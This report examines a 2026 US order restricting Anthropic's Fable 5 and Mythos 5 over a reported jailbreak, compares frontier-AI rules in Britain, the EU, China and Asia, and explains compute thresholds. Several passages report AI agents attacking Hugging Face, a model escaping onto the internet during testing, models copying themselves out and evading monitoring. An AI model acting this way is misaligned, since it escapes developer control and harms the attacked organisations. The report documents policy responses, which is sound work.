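David Sacks, who still had an advisory role in the administration, gave the fullest public statement of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the safeguards could fail, and that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness"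 and that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had paused access.

Kessler denied that the department had acted on Jassy's word. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When members pressed him on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, the government's testing centre. The government has not published any such evaluation. According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, officials presented their evidence verbally. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, which would have made the case much more urgent.

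Anthropic replied that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities as Fable. It said every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also produce the same demonstration code. In its view, Amazon had got Fable to do routine defensive work that the filters block only as a precaution.

Anthropic had a lot at stake, as it had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion and was preparing to go public. It also chose which models to compare. Two outside experts broadly agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government had reacted far more strongly than the findings justified. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, spoke with technical staff involved and said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models, according to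 Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris is not fully independent, since Anthropic brought her in to assess the report, but her account is still the closest there is to a public outside assessment of Amazon's evidence.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the answers Amazon obtained were not very dangerous, but not whether the same technique could have obtained more dangerous ones. If it had also worked for the most harmful requests, any member of the public who learned it could have used Fable as an attacker would use Mythos 5.

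Anthropic's answer depends on what it calls a safety margin in its classifiers. It had tuned them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked clearly safe got through. A bypass could therefore get some of these probably harmless requests through without coming close to the ones the classifiers mainly exist to stop. Anthropic also says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to Mythos, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour.

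The best evidence for this would be a government test, and Anthropic reports that there was one. It says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Those words come from Anthropic's summary, not from a CAISI publication. If the summary is accurate, it is awkward for the government, because it covers the safeguards in place on 12 June, and CAISI is the body Kessler named when members asked who assesses these risks.

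### Why did the order cover Mythos 5?

Officials also restricted Mythos 5, which never had all of Fable's safeguards and went only to selected partners. A way to bypass Fable's safeguards does not explain that restriction. Two other official concerns explain it better.

One reason was to gain time. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. Transformer reports that an official thought this might take a few weeks. On this view, the severity of one jailbreak matters less than delaying wide access until the government is ready. The official also said that other companies' models were not national security threats because they had not passed the bar Mythos set. Anthropic had given some support to that distinction by claiming that Mythos 5 was better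 than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The other concern was who already had access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company's access was quickly cut off when the government asked. News accounts suggested the firm was SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

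This makes it likely that Amazon's report prompted the order but was not the only reason for it. It also helps explain why Mythos 5 came back first, although it is more dangerous if misused. Officials could approve its users one by one, whereas only the disputed safeguards separated Fable's users from the underlying model. Some observers suspect retaliation for Anthropic's separate quarrel with the Pentagon, but the concerns about spread do not depend on that motive.

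### What Anthropic agreed to

Before Fable returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that users are notified when a request is blocked and passed to the less capable Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging more often than before.

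Security experts had predicted this drawback. Moussouris had said that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Stamos organised an open letter in which nearly 150 signatories from the security industry asked the administration to reverse the order. "They've set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research," he said.

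In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic would work with the government on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models and would report malicious activity, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic's own list is more detailed:

- Government partners will get earlier access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
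- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will let them test the repairs.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government.
- It will help to develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of this continued work that Anthropic and the government had been doing for almost two years. The terms were also less voluntary than the list suggests, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. In July, when Kessler was asked what would make the next developer come forward, he said other companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Those tools give the government a way to penalise developers who decline the voluntary review under Order 14409, which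 has no penalty of its own.

Anthropic also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Other available tools can do the same | Significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow set of targets | Works for many different offensive tasks |
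| Ease of weaponisation | Takes skill and many attempts | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already widely available online |

The first criterion, capability gain, is the same idea as uplift. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique scores low on it, which favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. The other three criteria are harder to score from public information, and they include breadth, which officials had most reason to worry about.

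With a shared scale, the two sides could at least have said which score they disagreed on. But they would still have had to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model used by millions of people. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials at first wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many experts think no developer can provide that, so a workable standard has to tolerate some jailbreaks. Neither Lutnick nor Kessler has said publicly how many jailbreaks would be acceptable, or how severe they could be.

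### The case for a review agency

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government lacked a trusted way to check Amazon's claim and had no measured response available once it believed the claim. He proposes that Congress create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers, proper funding and protections against control by the industry it oversees. In time, allied countries would recognise one another's reviews. He does not assume Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, and he thinks the same process should apply to every developer whose model raises comparable questions.

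One objection to such an agency is that companies would capture it or politicians would misuse it. Rasser replies that the existing arrangement has the same weakness, since one company's unverified claim about another's product had just led to a worldwide shutdown. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having no agency keeps politics out of the decision. It is less persuasive as a defence of a new agency, because a permanent body with emergency powers could do more damage if captured or misused than an occasional letter of doubtful legality.

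The technical check did not require a new institution. CAISI had already tested frontier models, and running Amazon's prompts on a few rival models would probably have taken days at most. But no rule required the government to do this before issuing an order, or very soon afterwards. Congress could impose that rule on CAISI. However, CAISI belongs to the department that issued the order, and a company might reasonably doubt its judgment of a decision by its own secretary, so Rasser has a case for putting the testers somewhere more independent.

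His case for intermediate remedies is stronger. The dispute ended when Anthropic added a filter for one technique. With the right powers, officials could have set a deadline for adding that filter and left Fable running in the meantime, or limited its use for security work. Export controls gave them only a crude choice between requiring a license and allowing free access. An agency would still need the power to order a complete shutdown if criminals were already using a jailbreak to cause serious harm. Congress could require the agency to show its evidence to a court within days.

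Some people supported giving the government clear powers. Shortly before the order, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, provided the law guarded against favouritism. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set standards if the government is going to switch models on and off. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but told the House hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

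William Reinsch, who once ran the Commerce Department's export controls, doubts that any arrangement removes the tradeoff between security and commerce. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that weak controls let adversaries get dangerous technology, while strict ones cost American companies sales and encourage customers to find or build alternatives. He gives night vision equipment, satellites and encryption as earlier examples. He thinks it is a delusion to expect a permanent technical fix. An agency could weigh these risks more carefully than officials did in one day, but its controls would still sometimes be too strict or too weak.

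Leaving things as they are also has a drawback. The Center for Data Innovation warns that companies may be less open about vulnerabilities if they see openness punished with a recall. Amazon's researchers told Anthropic about the flaw, as security researchers are supposed to, but the next company to find one may hesitate before mentioning it to anyone in Washington. Published criteria would reduce the fear of a recall, whichever body applied them.

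Even a well-designed agency would have limited reach. If Anthropic's tests are correct, Kimi K2.7 could do everything that Amazon got Fable to do. Its developer is Chinese, so no American regulator could have ordered the model's withdrawal.

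## What have Britain, the European Union, China and others done?

In the June 2026 order, the United States acted against one of its own companies. Other governments worry about many of the same models, but their options depend partly on where the developers are. The strongest models come from American and Chinese companies. Britain therefore has to ask for access, the European Union can set conditions for selling in its market, and China can give orders to its own developers.

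### Britain: access without authority

In 2023 the British government recruited a small taskforce of researchers to study frontier models. In November, the month of the Bletchley summit, it turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. According to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, this was the world's first publicly backed institute of its kind. The institute tests models, studies safeguards and advises ministers, but it isn't a regulator, and companies give it access voluntarily.

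That access came slowly. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had still not let AISI test their models before release, although companies at the Bletchley summit had backed such tests. By the end of that year AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. In 2026, early access to Mythos let AISI publish results that most governments could not have produced.

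If AISI finds something alarming, it can tell the developer, warn ministers or publish its findings, but it cannot delay the release. A company that disliked the findings could also refuse access next time, which gives the institute a reason to be tactful.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the institute would replace "Safety" in its name with "Security". In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the institute's work on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or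 freedom of speech.

The same press release announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow. The British government was therefore seeking Anthropic's help while also examining its models for dangers, and AISI depended on the company's goodwill for access to them.

The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, objected to the change for a different reason in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025). It saw AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a sign that Britain wanted to use frontier AI in defence. It argued that such models have security weaknesses, so putting them into military systems could make the country less safe. This is a fair reason for caution when buying AI, but it isn't an argument against testing models.

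Loss of control remained a concern. Kyle said in a statement to the Commons on 24 February that the country had to consider risks from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious users (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI has since become part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister.

Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised the same concern in an October 2025 speech that was mostly about terrorism and hostile states. He said terrorists were already using AI for propaganda and to scout targets, while states were using it to manipulate elections and improve cyberattacks (Insurance Journal, 2025). He then raised the potential future risk of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The Independent (2025) reported that British spies had begun work on the problem. The risk has looked less speculative since OpenAI's agents attacked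 Hugging Face in July 2026.

Britain has been slower to legislate than to test models. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no such bill by the end of 2025. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which MPs began debating in January 2026, concerns data centres and IT suppliers. The Crime and Policing Bill does target models. It would make it a crime to possess or supply AI tools designed to produce images of child sexual abuse, but these are specialised image generators, very different from the models AISI tests.

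### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act, a law from 2024, mostly regulates uses of AI, such as hiring and policing. A separate part covers general-purpose models and places extra duties on the makers of the most capable ones, which it calls models with "systemic risk". Since August 2025 these companies have had to:

- evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour
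- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the models, and the buildings and hardware that house them, against theft and attack

In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains in more detail how companies can comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that follow the code can more easily show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but is still bound by the act.

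Signatories to the code must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to distort what people believe or do. American and British officials also test for the first three. But three of the four risks would never make a model "covered" under the US order.

Under the code, a developer gives the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, but doesn't have to wait for approval. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. Such a deadline would have done little to speed up OpenAI's discovery of its own agents in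 July, because the company's monitoring had missed them.

The EU has kept these duties while softening others. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the bloc's technology laws, changes the AI Act in ways that critics think favour business (Carolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit*). A duty on certain organisations to assess how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights was due to begin in August 2026, but the package delays it until December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission's power to enforce the rules on frontier models took effect on schedule.

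### Enforcement after August 2026

The Commission could enforce those rules from 2 August, about two weeks after the Hugging Face attack became public. It first used its powers later that month, when it demanded information from some unnamed developers of the most advanced models, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, asked how they stopped "humans or AI" from stealing a model, which covers a model copying itself out of the developer's systems. She also asked how much access they gave to outside evaluators and how they monitored use after release.

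Besides addressing security in this first round, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with European copyright rules. The same officials therefore use the same legal tools to handle a dispute over novelists' royalties and one over agents that break into servers.

The Commission's tools get stronger in stages. A company must answer a formal request, and if it ignores a second one, it risks a fine. The Commission can then evaluate a model itself, order specific safety measures, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. That is far more than New York's new law allows for a first violation.

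In October the Commission asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic about a model that had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's summary of Euronews reporting, says the Commission asked because officials thought the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Virkkunen said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

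In November the Commission asked further questions, which Uuk summarises: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people familiar with the matter who spoke to Bloomberg. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open in December or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

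An investigation would face a legal problem because the AI Act exempts research, as well as testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the act applies. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The exemption may not cover both models in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI never meant to release one of them, so that model fits the exemption closely. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. If it was already on sale in the EU, the Commission could argue that the duty to manage its risks also applied to OpenAI's own tests. If the exemption does cover both, the law has a large gap, because a developer may keep its most capable models in its laboratory for months before releasing them, or never release them.

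Another weakness is that the AI Office relies heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the EU to develop its own ability to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to use every measure up to removing a model from the market.

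### The Paris pledges

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers, in Paris and by video, to agree on the safety of frontier models. The resulting declaration (full text in Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) is more specific than the 2023 Bletchley Declaration. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating models, especially for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format.

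Developers promised to build ways of shutting their models down, "including during training and internal use", which covers tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The text also calls for whistleblower channels and faster sharing of information on serious incidents. It mentions the risk of "abliteration", a technique that stops an open-weight model from refusing requests, and says developers should address it while keeping the benefits of openness.

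Several of these promises have loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that now allows little outside testing could claim to be keeping its promise. The signatories only "recognize the value" of improving how they share incident reports. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no common limit on how dangerous a model may be.

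The Dutch ministry lists nine signatory states, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Stanciuc's list omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and adds the Japanese company Sakana AI. If the ministry's list is right, Britain signed this text after refusing to sign the one at the 2025 Paris summit, which it thought was too weak on security.

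The missing signatories are more important. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign. Neither did China, Google or Meta. The agreement therefore did not include the two countries where companies build the strongest models, although OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted it themselves.

### The leaders' meeting in Dublin

Four days later the heads of the EU's 27 governments met in Dublin. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, believed this was the first time EU leaders had discussed AI together. He split the discussion into two parts. The first covered Europe's ability to compete in AI, with Mistral's chief executive as a guest, and the second covered the technology's risks, with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers.

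Many people in Dublin were thinking about cybersecurity that week. Carolan describes recent attacks on supermarket refrigeration in Ireland and a wave of hoax bomb threats, though nothing links these to AI agents. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the leaders arrived with "rogue agents on their minds".

Most of the meeting's announcements were about money. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, described plans to spend around €30 billion on building seven large computing centres. Costa stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the leaders would return to AI in February 2027. They announced no new duty or restriction in response to the rogue agents. That left the response to the AI Office, which already had the legal powers. The leaders' backing might matter if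 the Commission decides to fine or restrict an American company.

Von der Leyen had sounded more cautious in September, when she said in her annual address to the European Parliament that the EU would bring AI laboratories together to discuss how public authorities could help them "pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown*). Asking the leading laboratories to slow down does not quite contradict investing in European models, since a slowdown would give Europe more time to catch up, and American companies will probably notice that benefit to Europe.

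### China: content first, then catastrophe

Chinese has one common word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, so it is hard to convey in Chinese that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Chinese policy texts use *anquan* when discussing accidents, hacking, weapons and political stability.

In February 2025, China's Communist Party leadership and its cabinet, the State Council, revised the National Emergency Response Plan, which sets out how officials should prepare for disasters. The new version lists AI risks alongside threats such as epidemics and cyberattacks, but it doesn't place duties on developers.

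A Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The framework warns that models could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and make hacking easier. It also considers the possibility that a future system could acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

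Government-backed documents on risk rarely mention self-awareness. This framework mentions it only as a possibility, with no test for it and no legal consequence. The framework also suggests grading AI systems partly by their level of "intelligence", which seems to mean roughly how capable and autonomous they are, along with where and how widely people use them. Even so, it comes closer than any American or European rule to making a model's mind an official concern.

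China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. It commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and supervision. Regulators can use it as a legal basis for later rules, but by itself it requires little of a company that is about to release a model.

China's demanding rules are older and mostly concern content. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The service must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce material that incites people to overthrow the state. A company can't properly launch without completing this procedure, which officials call a filing. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

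A technical document from February 2024 sets out the assessment. Companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breach of privacy, and at least 90% of the sampled answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse. It also had to answer nearly all of a separate set of harmless questions, many on sensitive subjects such as history and politics, so a developer could not pass by making the model refuse everything.

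The same document advised developers to watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological and chemical weapons. It set no test questions or pass mark for these dangers. China has required something close to a licence for public chatbots since 2023, but the test mostly measured whether they produced prohibited content.

China's leadership sees both a model that spreads banned political ideas and a model that helps someone attack a power grid as threats to stability, and one regulator handles much of the response to both. But a safeguard against one does little to prevent the other. A model could answer every question about Tiananmen Square as the authorities wish and still write excellent code for cyberattacks.

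China's 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do much less to restrict a company that publishes model weights for foreigners to download. The government can also restrict technology exports. In 2020 it added some AI technologies, including personalised recommendation algorithms, to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok. But Chinese companies were still publishing the weights of strong models in 2026, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, so the government had not used its export powers to keep such models in the country. It has a commercial and diplomatic interest in people around the world building on them.

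### South Korea, Japan and South-East Asia

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and have a system for responding to incidents. The threshold is so high that officials expected few if any models to meet it at first. The duties resemble the EU's, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial sum for a frontier developer. The government also promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted.

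Japan passed a lighter AI law in May 2025, which asks companies to cooperate with the government and lets officials investigate harm and give guidance, but sets no penalties. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. The name echoes the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, once chaired. That board has influence because its members accept its standards, so an AI version would need the United States and China to take part.

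Indonesia and Malaysia took the most drastic measures of the group. In January 2026 both blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. They lifted the blocks within weeks, after the company promised changes. Neither country builds frontier models, and the problem was clear without a testing institute. Both countries acted because of the harm to the people in the pictures, which had little to do with national security.

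### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint statement. The American side complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese side about American restrictions on its technology companies. In November that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a narrow promise about military use of AI and did not cover what either country's companies could release.

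A broader agreement would be harder because each government sees the other's models as part of the threat, and neither is likely to share its secret tests of hacking ability. Virkkunen says the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. China is not in the G7, so of these three, only the G20 and the United Nations, which are larger and slower, could produce a deal that includes both powers.

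### Comparing the strength of the measures

| Place | Testing | Duties on developers | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary, before release | State laws only | Export order against two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
| Britain | Voluntary, before release | None requiring AISI tests | AISI has no power to block |
| European Union | Required of developers; AI Office can also test | Binding since August 2025 | Can withdraw models; still at the information stage in early December 2026 |
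| China | Required for public services, mainly on content | Binding since August 2023 | No public launch without registration |
| South Korea | Required above a compute threshold | Binding since January 2026 | Small fines, initially suspended |
| Japan | Voluntary | Cooperation, without penalties | None in the 2025 law |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Played no part in the blocks | Played no part in the blocks | Temporary blocks on Grok, January 2026 |

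Governments outside the United States also worry about dangerous models. Britain was testing models for hacking and weapons skills before Trump returned to office, and the EU made developers examine those risks while the United States was dropping its own reporting requirement. China's framework describes loss of control more vividly than any of the others.

Governments restrict models on security grounds much less often. The United States imposes the weakest general duties of the three largest powers but took the most forceful single step against a frontier model. China routinely controls access to models, mainly for political reasons. The EU has the most complete legal powers over misuse and loss of control, and the investigations it is preparing would be the first real test of those powers.

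Even a successful trial would have geographical limits. If the Commission withdrew a model from the European market, the developer could still run it everywhere else, including in its own laboratory, where the summer's incidents began.

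## How do officials decide which models are dangerous enough to matter?

A duty to test or report works only if developers can tell which models it applies to. Lawmakers have defined those models by how much computation is used to train them, how well they perform dangerous tasks, how much harm they could cause, or some combination of these.

### Four legal definitions

President Biden's Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), applied to the "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a model with broad training data, many possible uses and at least tens of billions of parameters (also called weights). The model must also perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples are helping non-experts get chemical,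 biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

Safeguards did not affect whether a model met this definition. A model that refused every question about pathogens still counted if it could answer them once someone removed its safeguards.

In *Article 3*, the European Commission's official online text of the AI Act's definitions, "systemic risk" means a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

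This makes the EU's standard relative to the most advanced models. A model can fall behind the frontier and remain just as useful to an attacker, and the best model in the world would count as having high-impact capabilities even if it were fairly harmless.

A model counts as a "covered frontier model" under President Trump's Order 14409 if its hacking ability reaches a secret threshold. The Federal Register text gives no figure for computation, size or harm, and the Congressional Research Service points out that the order doesn't define the term.

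California's SB 53 is the most specific about harm. In the State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
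- carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that people could already find elsewhere in much the same form, so it roughly counts only the danger a model adds. It covers an attack on a power grid by an agent acting alone, but apparently not one in which a criminal directs each step with a model's help. The test under Order 14409 should detect the model's hacking ability in both cases.

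| Term | Computation | Performance | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use foundation model (US, 2023, since repealed) | Not in the definition, but reporting began at 10²⁶ operations | High, at tasks that threaten security, the economy or health | "Serious risk", no figure |
| Model with systemic risk (EU) | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Matches or exceeds the most advanced models | "Significant impact", no figure |
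| Covered frontier model (US, 2026) | None | Passes a secret threshold on a hacking test | None |
| Catastrophic risk (California) | Applies to models above 10²⁶ operations | Expert weapons help, unsupervised crime or evading control | Over 50 people killed or badly hurt, or over $1 billion in damage |

None of the four definitions mentions understanding, consciousness or general intelligence. The closest term is "generality", which the EU and California both use in defining the broader class of models. It refers to the range of things a model can do. Order 14110 lists "deception" as one way of evading control. The word normally implies an intention to mislead, but the order doesn't require officials to find one. California's drafters compared a model's conduct with a human's, apparently so that nobody would have to decide whether a model can intend to steal.

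The four legal definitions don't use the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. Legislators could have used it. The Future of Life Institute (2023), which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, proposed a set of risk tiers that included one for models with "AGI potential".

### Counting the operations

Training a model takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplying and adding. The thresholds in the table count these operations. Engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

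C = 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes during training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

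Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of 10²⁶, the threshold in Biden's order and California's law. A model with this many parameters would reach the EU's threshold after training on about 4 trillion tokens, and the American one after about 41 trillion.

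Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the EU's threshold. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. An annex to the Act lists what it must consider, including the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles.

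The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate how much compute a model will use before training starts. A dangerous skill may only become apparent afterwards, when the company has already spent the money and has a model that somebody could steal. Outsiders can also roughly check the calculation if they know which chips the company used and for how long. SB 53 requires California's officials, when they review its definitions, to consider how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether others can verify the answer.

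Biden's order also required reports from the owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. Running at full capacity, such a cluster could perform 10²⁶ operations in under 12 days. Officials would therefore have known where someone could train a reportable model, even if they hadn't heard of the model.

### Why computation is a poor measure of danger

Biden's order shows one of the problems with judging models by how much computation went into training them. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the genetic code of viruses, the order required reporting at 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. Its drafters evidently thought a fairly small model could be dangerous if it had learned from the right data.

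Training methods also improve, so developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. *Recital 111*, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, recommends adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplementing it with measures of what models can do. The act lets the European Commission make those changes, but the threshold was still 10²⁵ operations in the version of the law dated 27 July 2026.

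LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists distillation and reinforcement learning among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. Distillation can give a small model some of a large model's ability without a comparable amount of training. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and an algorithm strengthens the behaviour that succeeded, which can greatly improve skills such as coding after the main training run. California's drafters partly addressed this by counting computation used for reinforcement learning and other later changes towards the 10²⁶ threshold.

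What a model can do also depends on how much computation it uses when it runs. In the British tests, Mythos was still making progress near its token limit, and officials could not have predicted from the total number of training operations how much better it would do with a higher limit.

A compute threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will train models that exceed a fixed threshold but are not near the frontier. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed federal testing rules that address this by adding a financial criterion, according to Quartz (2026). The rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developers either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

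The financial criterion spares universities and start-ups from tests they might struggle to pay for, but a company's revenue is a poor measure of what its model can do. California's law has the same weakness, because it places its heaviest duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. The state's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models less advanced than the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions.

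Compute thresholds are most useful for deciding which models to examine, but somebody has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous.

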